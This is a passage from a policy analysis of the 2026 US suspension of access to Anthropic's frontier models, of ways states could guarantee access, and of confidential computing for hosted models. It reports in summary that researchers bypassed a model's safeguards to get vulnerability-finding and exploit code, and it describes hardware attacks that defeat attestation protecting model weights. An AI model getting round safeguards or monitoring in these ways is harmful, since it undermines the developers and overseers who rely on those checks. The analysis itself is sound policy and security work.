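The government and Anthropic disagree about what caused the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who considered the bypass grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

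Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). If so, the government's approval before launch did not protect access to the model three days later.

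Access returned in two stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

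On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the reporters Frenkel and Swanson, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

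Foreign customers got back a slightly different service. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it admits the filter also stops more coding requests that are harmless. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

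### Why the order was legally new

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

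Rozenshtein separates three things that such an order might control. The first is the weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself, though a customer using an API never receives them. The second is dangerous answers, such as working attack code, which might count as information needed to build a controlled item. The third is any use of the running model by a foreigner, and the June order covered all such use.

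The Commerce Department had previously considered remote use of software to be a service, not an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

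The order also covered far more countries than one of its legal grounds would suggest. Commerce relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that rule applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to people with no link to those countries or to intelligence work, such as a Canadian nurse. The order's other legal ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

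The best argument for Commerce is that access passes on part of the technology if a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that export rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

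These objections seem strong, but they would have been little help to a ministry in June. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from much of the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. A state that depends on a hosted model therefore cannot count on a court to restore access in time.

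### GPT-5.6 and the chip rule

The next restriction came without a legal order. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview for partners based in the United States, whose overseas employees could also use the models (eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026)). OpenAI objected that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners".

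*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. Commerce then cleared a wide release, which OpenAI set for 9 July, so allies waited only 13 days longer than the first American users. But a promise that the host government will issue no orders would not have covered this case, because OpenAI had agreed to a request rather than obeyed an order. An executive order of 2 June describes early government access to new models as voluntary, but what had just happened to Anthropic gave other developers good reason to provide it.

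By September, Lutnick was saying that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and that the administration trusted it (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). This suggests that Anthropic's customers' access depends partly on how well the company gets on with the government.

Commerce extended its reach again with a rule on chips, in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold given in Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that foreign operators already serving such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule also requires licences for chips going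 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The rule mainly targets China and does not control models, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it appears to regulate a service that non-American companies provide outside the United States. Commerce had earlier supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legal authority, but then issued the rule without waiting for Congress. A host in an allied country must now consider Washington's rules as well as its own government's if it uses American chips.

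### Six forms of guarantee

The table sets out who has to keep each kind of promise and who could stop them, assuming an American developer.

| Guarantee | Who must comply | Who could override it | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | The developer | The US government, by forbidding the service | A small refund |
| Developer's capital in the user state | The developer | The US government | More lobbying for an exemption |
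| Treaty duty | The US government | The president or Congress | Possibly an exemption for allied governments |
| Several hosts | At least one host | Any government with power over all of them | Another model, but not Fable 5 |
| Weights in escrow | The key holders and the state where the copy sits | The US government, if it controls enough keys | None, unless the waiting period was under 18 days |
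| Stock of older models | No one, after delivery | The user state itself | Little, because older models stayed online |

Only the treaty binds the party that caused the June cut-off. The first two guarantees bind a company that was willing to serve its customers but could not lawfully do so. The others are meant to make a cut-off less harmful.

### Contract damages

A contract works best against a developer that breaks its promise for commercial reasons, such as by moving chips to a better-paying customer. It is weaker when the law forbids the service. Many contracts excuse a supplier that a government has ordered to stop, and a sensible company would not risk criminal penalties to avoid paying damages.

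Spencer Fane found that typical contracts had no suitable remedy for the June suspension. It was too long for the small credits customers get after a technical fault, and perhaps too short to let them cancel. The firm advises customers to ask for remedies that grow with the length of a suspension, starting with prompt notice and lower fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract. These terms are useful, and a government could get them without a diplomatic agreement.

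Compensation would still be modest. If a ministry pays $20 million a year, its fees for 18 days come to about $1 million, however much the disruption costs. The ministry could ask the developer to cover its losses even when a government orders the cut-off. But if the loss would be $100 million and the yearly risk is 10 percent, the developer would have to charge at least $10 million a year for that promise, raising the ministry's annual bill by at least half. The ministry would be buying insurance, and might do better to spend the money on a fallback.

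### Capital in the other party's territory

Under Leicht's compute-for-access deal, a developer that breaks its promise risks losing a data centre in the user state. A one-gigawatt site costs nearly $40 billion. If that is written off over five years, each idle day would waste about $22 million, or $400 million over 18 days. The risk of such a loss could deter the developer from favouring its customers at home and, as Leicht hopes, give it a reason to lobby Washington.

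But cutting the power in response to an order like the one in June would punish the wrong party, since Anthropic already wanted the controls lifted. Banks would also bear some of the cost. Dechert warns that licensing limits can reduce both a data centre's revenue and its value as collateral, and the lenders may include the user state's own banks. The state could seize the building, but it could not run the model without the keys.

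Iran learned from its investment in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, that it matters which country a shared plant is in. In the mid-1970s, the Shah's government lent France $1 billion for the plant and took an indirect 10 percent stake, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government stopped paying and demanded its loan back. When Iran later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to deliver it. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

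France had an argument for withholding the uranium, because Iran had stopped its payments first. But the affair is still a warning to any state that plans to buy a share in a jointly owned model and leave the weights with the host. Iran's shares gave it a claim to money, which it eventually received, but no way to get the uranium out of France. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

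### A treaty duty on the host state

A treaty could forbid the host government from cutting off a named ally except on stated grounds, with notice, evidence and a time limit. The United States has a similar arrangement for weapons. Since September 2024, American rules have let approved firms and agencies in Australia and Britain receive most defence technology without individual licences. Washington first certified that both countries' export controls were comparable to its own, and kept a list of excluded technologies.

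An exemption for allied governments would therefore have been easy to write in June, and the list attached to the letter of 26 June shows one way. But it would not have worked on 12 June unless Anthropic could tell the exempted users from everyone else. A user state should ask for separate accounts whose users the developer has already checked. This is cheap and needs no treaty, and without it a developer may have to cut off customers it could lawfully serve.

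The treaty should also cover informal requests to developers, or it would miss cases like GPT-5.6. It would have to bind the host's whole government, because a promise from one department may mean little. WilmerHale reports that Commerce's own bureau described the November chip rule as written "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Congress can override such a treaty with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Most trade agreements also let a government ignore its duties for essential security reasons, the ground Commerce gave in June. A treaty would still discourage a cut-off, since the host would have to break a public promise to an ally. Allies do not yet have such a treaty. After the controls ended, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign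 minister, asked for trusted partners to be "included in the process" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*).

### Several hosts

Two hosts are much safer than one only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. Suppose each host has a 10 percent chance of cutting a state off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 percent. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from the risk of an American order that would stop both hosts, the chance is at least 8 percent. The state would then be paying for a second host that adds little protection against its largest risk.

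Sites in several countries do not solve this if they all run the same American model, because the June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A second American developer would have helped somewhat, because GPT-5.5 remained available. But from 26 to 30 June, Washington was restricting the newest models of both companies. Independence from Washington requires a developer outside the United States, and preferably chips that do not need American approval.

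Europe's experience with satellite navigation gives an idea of what it costs to build an alternative to a service that another state controls. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal inaccurate, by up to about 100 metres, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a region during a conflict. European transport ministers approved their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, after the Pentagon had urged them not to build it. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion.

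Having two systems has been useful, though not yet in the situation Europe feared. In July 2019, a technical fault stopped Galileo for about a week, and receivers that could use both systems relied on GPS. Users of AI models could fall back on a second supplier in the same way, but fourteen years would be far too long to wait for one.

Washington also made its own promise about GPS more credible by announcing in 2007 that the next generation of satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal. A developer could do much the same by installing a model on a sealed machine whose permission to run never expires. But the United States kept some power over navigation, because in 2004 it had persuaded Europe to design Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them in a war zone without jamming their own military signal. AI hosts will probably want to keep a similar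 power.

### Weights in escrow

Escrow is common in the software business. A customer that depends on a small supplier pays a third party to hold the program's source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Escrow for a frontier model might work similarly.

1. The developer places an encrypted copy of the weights at a secure site outside its own country, and replaces it whenever it releases a new version.
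2. It splits the decryption key into five shares, any three of which are enough to unlock the copy, and gives them to different parties.
3. The agreement lists the events that allow release, such as a cut-off lasting more than a set number of days.
4. If such an event occurs, the key holders unlock the copy on chips at the site, which then serve the user state. The state does not have to receive the weights itself.

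The hard part is deciding who holds the shares. If the developer and other parties under American control hold three, they can block any release, because the two remaining shares are too few to unlock the model. If they hold two, the other holders can unlock it without them. To guarantee the user state access, the developer would therefore have to give up its veto and accept that foreigners could run its most valuable asset against its wishes.

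Washington could also block the deposit of weights abroad. Weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, so the Commerce Department could require a licence before they leave the country. Once the copy was abroad, Washington could still threaten to penalise the foreign key holders or cut off their governments' supply of chips. The state hosting the site would have to resist this pressure, and it may be a close American ally.

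The length of the waiting period is also hard to set. With a seven-day limit, the key holders would have released Fable 5 on 19 June, while Anthropic and the government were still arguing about whether its safeguards worked, but with a 30-day limit they would not have released it at all. The site also needs enough chips and staff to serve the model, or the released weights would be of no immediate use. Each deposit adds another copy of the weights to protect.

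The International Atomic Energy Agency has solved some of these problems for nuclear fuel by running a reserve. The agency opened a storage site in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. Donors gave $150 million. A state can buy from the reserve if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. The state must also accept full international safeguards, and the agency must have found that it has not diverted nuclear material. The agency's director general then decides on the request, so the former supplier has no veto.

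Kazakhstan, which hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, must let the fuel leave the country. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked and its neighbours could block rail shipments, the agency has also signed transit agreements with Russia and China. No state is known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody has tested these promises in a crisis.

The bank works because the agency owns the uranium, and uranium from one supplier is much like uranium from another. No international body owns a frontier model or could buy an equivalent from someone else. The bank's conditions for releasing uranium are a better precedent. They protect a customer that is cut off for political reasons, but not one that has broken the safety rules. An AI escrow could have similar conditions, applied by an independent person, but no frontier developer appears to have agreed to such an escrow.

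### A stock of older models

A developer that will not put its newest model in escrow may be willing to license an old one. After delivery, the user state can keep running the model without anyone's permission, as long as the licence does not expire and the machine does not have to contact the developer. Los Alamos has this kind of assured access to o3, though Los Alamos and OpenAI are in the same country.

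Unlike stockpiled fuel, a stored model does not run out with use, so one copy can last as long as the chips do. But it also loses value in storage, which fuel does not, because everyone else's models improve. A stored model therefore suits a tax office better than a cyber-defence agency.

Open-weight models are easier for a host to add, since nobody has to agree to license them, but new ones may come out less often. VOA reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could slip to more than a year apart if the November rule cut off all its computing power abroad. If new open-weight models did become less frequent, a licensed closed model would be a more valuable addition.

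In June, most users needed neither kind of stock because they could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. The stock is insurance against the host withdrawing everything, which would be much worse. States should probably still buy it first, because it is the only guarantee on the list that does not depend on someone else's good behaviour during the crisis.

### What hosts reply

Hosts say they have no interest in scaring away customers. A host that cuts off paying users loses revenue and drives them to competitors. The United States wants to sell AI abroad, and in July 2025 President Trump created a programme to offer allies complete packages of chips, tools and models. After the directive, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that "we won't buy" models that someone could switch off overnight (DW).

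This incentive did not prevent the June order. The companies earn the revenue, but the government decides on the controls, and officials may care more about a security threat or a quarrel with one company. The prospect of lost sales may have helped end the order sooner. Three days into the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick solution because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign revenue therefore seems to protect better against a cut-off of several months than against one of two weeks. It protects small, poor customers least, since a host would lose little revenue by cutting them off.

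A state's threat to leave is also credible only if it has an alternative. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that broad or unpredictable restrictions may push allies to build their own capacity. Building it would take years, and in the meantime a state that needs the best cyber model has few alternatives to an American one.

The other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model may turn out to be dangerous after its release, and somebody has to be able to withdraw it. Anthropic accepted this even while protesting against the directive, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An absolute guarantee of access would remove that power, and escrow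 or a licensed copy could leave a dangerous model running in another country after the host had switched it off at home.

A user state can accept that a host may withdraw access for safety and still ask for proof that safety is the reason. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would be rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easily others could find them. An agreement could require the host to publish or share a score before it cuts anyone off, with an exception of a few days for emergencies. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would have scored low on how far it took an attacker beyond existing tools, because weaker models could do the same.

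An agreement could also require equal treatment, so that the host could withdraw a model from an ally's power stations or security agencies only if it withdrew it from the same kinds of users at home. This clause would have mattered on 26 June, when American operators of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back and allied ones did not, but not on 12 June, when Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. The host could still break the promise, but its allies would know that it was treating them as a greater risk than its own citizens, and could ask why.

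## Whether host and user can check each other through confidential computing

A user state with guaranteed access still sends its questions to someone else's machines. The host could read them, keep copies, or secretly run a cheaper model than the state paid for. The owner of the weights risks having them stolen whenever someone else runs the machines, because whoever controls a computer can normally copy what is in its memory. A small developer that keeps its own model at an ally's site faces both kinds of risk.

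Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and messages in transit, but a machine has to decrypt the model's weights and the user's question to compute an answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes methods of computing on encrypted data as too immature for large models. Confidential computing confines the readable data to a protected area of the hardware that is meant to be hidden from the machine's operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates three roles, with a cloud company running the chip, a chip maker securing it, and the customer controlling the data.

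### One question, step by step

Suppose a health ministry uses a foreign developer's model on servers that a separate company operates. The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and add a sealed record of use at the end.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the operator, who can store and copy it but cannot read it.
2. A server starts in protected mode. The hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and signs the list with a key that traces back to the chip maker. This signed list is the attestation.
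3. The developer's key server compares the attestation with the software the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this protected area can open it.
4. The program in the protected area decrypts the weights and loads the model.
5. The ministry's computer requests an attestation too, and compares it with software that the ministry's own experts have examined. The attestation includes a public key. Anyone can lock a message with that key, but only the protected area can unlock it. The ministry uses it to encrypt the question.
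6. The program decrypts the question, runs the model, and encrypts the answer for the ministry. The operator sees only how much encrypted traffic passes and when.
7. The key server logs that it released a key. If the parties also want a record of use, the program writes one inside the protected area, encrypts it for the people they have agreed on, and signs it so that any later change shows.

These steps do not prove that the server is running the right model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loading program that works with many models, so its attestation is the same whichever weights it loads. To reveal a swapped model, the program also has to report a checksum of the weights, and the developer has to publish the checksum of the version it promised. A user state should ask for this addition, which would be small.

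### What each party still has to trust

| What they trust | Who controls it | What can happen if it fails | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip and its signing keys | The chip maker | An unprotected machine passes as a protected one | Very little |
| Firmware, the chip's built-in software | The chip maker writes it and the operator installs it | Someone reads the protected area | The version, but seldom the code |
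| The building | The operator or the state it stands in | Someone tampers with the machine | Seals, cameras and visits |
| The program that runs the model | The developer, the operator or an open-source project | It leaks questions or weights | All of it, if the code is public |
| The key server | Usually the developer | It gives the weights to unapproved software | Its log of releases |

The program is the easiest of these to check, provided everyone can see the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that reading the code is not enough, because whoever builds the program from it could add something. They suggest that each party build the program separately and check that the results are identical. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a less demanding arrangement, in which parties agree on signed files, network paths and logging rules without fully reviewing each other's code, though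 it notes that high-security users may want more. A state that sends military or medical questions should probably insist on full review.

Firmware is much harder to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's protection works from scattered documents and experiments. It found only one open-source component, the kernel module, and relies on guesswork for parts that could not be tested. It also found weaknesses, which were reported to Nvidia. A user state can therefore confirm that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or backdoors.

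The developer also has to decide where to put the key server. A cloud company's own key service is convenient, but the company, or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account, might use it to decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's premises avoids this risk but is harder to build well. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 in effect means using a third option, in which the key never leaves the protected area. With any of these options, the developer has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program once someone finds a flaw in them.

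### The systems that exist

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, shows how far a large company can go in letting users check the host. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple puts the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software is in that log. The servers are meant to keep nothing from a request after answering it, and Apple's staff cannot log in to see the data. Apple opened the system to outside researchers that October and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

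Apple makes the chip, writes the software and runs the servers, so users depend on one company for nearly everything. The public log still helps because Apple could not easily give one customer altered software without leaving a trace. The system protects users from Apple, but it offers little guidance on how Apple could run a model on a site it did not control.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted program that decrypts the model weights and passes them to the AI chip. Most of the other software stays outside this program and can change often without weakening the protection. The trusted program accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed.

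Anthropic called this early research and said it was too soon to predict what products might follow. Because some AI chips did not fully support confidential computing, the company would still rely on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and keep customers apart on shared machines. A separate server would decrypt each question to prepare it for the model, so the user would have to trust that server as well.

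Commercial versions are appearing. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, that aims to hide users' questions and the model's answers from the infrastructure company, the model's owner and Cohere itself. This is the company's own description, not an independent test. Because Cohere is Canadian, the service may interest governments that want a supplier outside the United States.

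Whether a host can offer confidential computing depends on its chips. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reviewed public documents and found that only Nvidia's AI chips appeared to have it built in. A Google representative told her at an October 2025 workshop that Google's own AI chips did not support it yet, and she found no equivalent in Amazon's. Anthropic uses all three companies' chips, so a customer would need to know which ones handle its questions.

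### How much it slows a model down

In 2023, Nvidia's H100 became the first AI chip to offer confidential computing. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that using it reduced the number of words an H100 could process by 4 to 8 percent, with smaller losses when the chip handled more requests at once or longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that traced much of the overhead to moving data between the main processor and the AI chip.

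The most detailed measurements are for the newer B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off.

| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One chip, with well-adjusted software | Under 1% |
| Four chips serving a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
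| Eight chips serving the same model | About 3% |
| Some standard software setups, without adjustment | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Confidential computing causes delays mainly by encrypting what passes between components, while the calculations hardly slow down. Each instruction that the processor sends to the AI chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one test, a step with 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long with the protection on, but only 4 percent longer when the software bundled the instructions into one. Encrypting traffic between AI chips adds a further delay, which better software cannot fully remove. Training loses more speed because it involves a lot of this traffic.

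Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but Nvidia similarly claims up to 98 percent of normal speed. Neither figure is evidence that the protection works, since Asad and Grunseid assumed it does and measured only the slowdown.

The quality of the software could change a state's costs by tens of millions of dollars. In the earlier example, two sites with 20 groups of 64 chips cost $38 million to $64 million. At a 3 percent loss, the state would need $1 million to $2 million of extra chips to serve the same number of users. At 35 percent, it would need $20 million to $35 million. This assumes that the percentages hold for groups of 64, which is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server with eight chips and expect links between servers to be harder to protect. Nvidia says the protection in its B200 and B300 servers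 covers up to eight chips.

### What people with physical access can do

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server defeat its protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. The attack worked against the current protected modes of Intel's and AMD's processors. It also undermined Nvidia's protected mode, which relies partly on the processor's protected area to prove that a machine is protected. An attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected, and both the developer's key server and the user's computer would then trust it.

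The chip makers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to stop. Asad and Grunseid took their measurements on a server with Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD has sometimes done more than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that it released updates in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access to exploit.

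According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, a second finding came in September 2026, when researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google showed that an attacker who already controlled a server's software and had brief physical access could defeat the protection with a device costing less than $200. On Intel's system, the attacker could take full control of a protected machine and forge attestations. The effect on AMD's system was more limited. A simple software update cannot fix the weakness. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and again called them out of scope.

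Users may also have trouble telling which machine they are connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research from TU Dresden that found someone could redirect a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one. Attestation shows which software is running but not which machine it is running on. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. In shared hosting, one compromised server at a badly guarded site might therefore endanger users who think they are connected to a well-guarded one.

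### When the distrusted party owns the building

The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud, where Amazon or Microsoft guards the building and the customer mostly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators. Confidential computing reduces the risk from all three, but its designers assumed that someone trustworthy would control physical access to the hardware.

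Each physical attack described above becomes much easier at an in-country site, where the user state may own the building and employ the guards. Nvidia promotes a design in which a developer keeps exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises, but says elsewhere that its protection does not stop physical attacks. A contract and the threat of a lawsuit may fill that gap if the customer is a bank, but they would do little to restrain an intelligence service.

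When an ally owns the building, the user state has the same problem in reverse, but it stands to lose less than the developer does. An ally that defeats the protection for a day can read that day's questions and perhaps any stored records, while a user state that does so may steal the whole model. Developers therefore have good reason to be stricter about foreign sites than users are about foreign hosts. RAND took this view in 2024, when it made protection against physical attack a requirement for SL4. elsiejang1 recalls that RAND found Nvidia's H100 did not meet that requirement.

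### Enclosures and joint guards

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a machine. That is enough to make an ally hesitate to spy on a partner's questions, since discovery would be embarrassing. It protects the owner of the weights much less, because the owner would learn of the theft only after the weights had been copied.

Enclosures that respond to tampering offer more protection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. However, a fault in the alarm could destroy millions of dollars' worth of chips. Erasing the keys would be a cheaper response to most alarms, and the operator could ask for new keys after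 an inspection.

Apple already combines several such measures. It photographs the components of each Private Cloud Compute server in high resolution, seals the server and switches on a tamper sensor before shipping it, then checks it again when it arrives. An outside observer monitors the process. This mainly protects against someone altering the hardware in transit. At a site shared by two governments, the dangerous period would begin after delivery, because someone has to open the machines to replace failed chips.

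Joint guards could oversee those repairs. The developer's country and the user state would each post staff at the site, and neither could open a rack without the other. Both would receive the camera footage. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so the guards would cost little compared with the chips. The developer would also have its own people on site to notice attempts to bribe or threaten the technicians.

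A government can expel foreign guards. Iran removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's surveillance cameras in 2022, during a dispute over its nuclear programme. If this happened at an AI site, the enclosures would have to erase the keys before anyone could break in, and the developer would stop releasing new ones. The state would be left with an encrypted copy of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even an encrypted copy has some value, since a thief can keep it until someone steals the key or finds a way to break the encryption.

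Joint guards seem to work better at an ally's facility, where the owner of the weights usually trusts the host government and the user state's staff only have to protect that state's questions. If the host expelled the staff, the user state could stop sending questions the same day.

### Checks between rival states

Rivals such as the United States and China would need stronger proof than a user and a friendly host would. Scher and Thiergart ask how such states could verify an agreement when either might use its intelligence services to cheat. They consider verification feasible for many agreements, but most of the methods they describe need years of research, and on-site inspections would have to fill the gaps.

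Some of the simplest checks are on the chips. Inspectors could count them, install cameras and confirm that none leave. They could then compare the work a site declares with the work its chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify how 6.9 million of those hours were used, the remaining 300,000 are too few to hide a training run that needs 5 million. It is harder to verify the declared work without seeing the secrets in it.

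Inspectors could repeat a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. If a host answered 1 percent of questions with a different model from the one it declared, inspectors who repeated 500 questions chosen at random would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those answered by the wrong model. If the host did so for only 1 question in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. The method requires an honest record of the questions and software that gives repeatable answers. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted site "a tall order", and a state that already distrusts the other's chips and guards is unlikely to send its model there.

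A less intrusive method limits what a site can do instead of reading its work. For example, chips could be wired in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. A group could still send out written answers, but it could not exchange enough data with other groups to join a large training run. Inspectors would mainly need to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them. This seems one of the more practical options for a shared hosting site, which is supposed to run models, not train them.

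Confidential computing would be most useful for letting the two sides test each other's models. Each side could approve the test program in advance, and attestation could show that the model tested was the one in use. Neither side would have to hand over its weights. But Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and findings from the next two years support that doubt. Until the hardware improves, rivals would have to rely mostly on inspectors, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

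### What encryption cannot prevent

Confidential computing cannot make anyone provide a service. Nvidia says that an operator can switch off the machine, block the network or refuse to start the model. The developer can also stop the service remotely by refusing to release the key when the server next restarts. Protecting the weights this way therefore makes it easier for the developer to cut off users.

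Confidential computing also gives power to the chip maker, and through it to the chip maker's government. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. The US government could try to make one of them sign a false attestation or weaken its firmware, though there is no public evidence that it has. It would be easier to order the company to stop vouching for chips in a particular country. Nvidia's terms for its confidential computing service already require customers to tell their users when Nvidia revokes any output. If the developer's key server relies on Nvidia's checks, such a revocation could stop the model from loading.

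SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, question how much digital sovereignty confidential computing can provide. The technology helps a state a lot if the state is worried about hackers and dishonest cloud staff, but much less if it mainly fears the American government.

Keeping users' questions private also makes misuse harder to detect. perfectforward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* presents it as an advantage that a provider cannot read users' questions and that no court can force it to hand them over. This is an advantage for a ministry worried about the US CLOUD Act, but the same protection would hide the questions of a criminal, or of a foreign army that had obtained a ministry's login.

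The parties could put a filter inside the protected area. Anthropic has suggested that the trusted program might refuse to run the model on a request unless a safety classifier, a program that looks for harmful requests, had signed it. The user state's experts would have to examine the filter and approve each update. Otherwise, the developer could change it to flag diplomatic documents instead of attacks.

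Filters make mistakes, so someone has to review what they flag. Suppose users send a million questions a day, of which ten are part of attacks. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand would produce about a thousand alerts a day. Nobody can pick out those nine without reading the flagged questions. The parties therefore need to agree on reviewers, who will sometimes see harmless questions from ministries.

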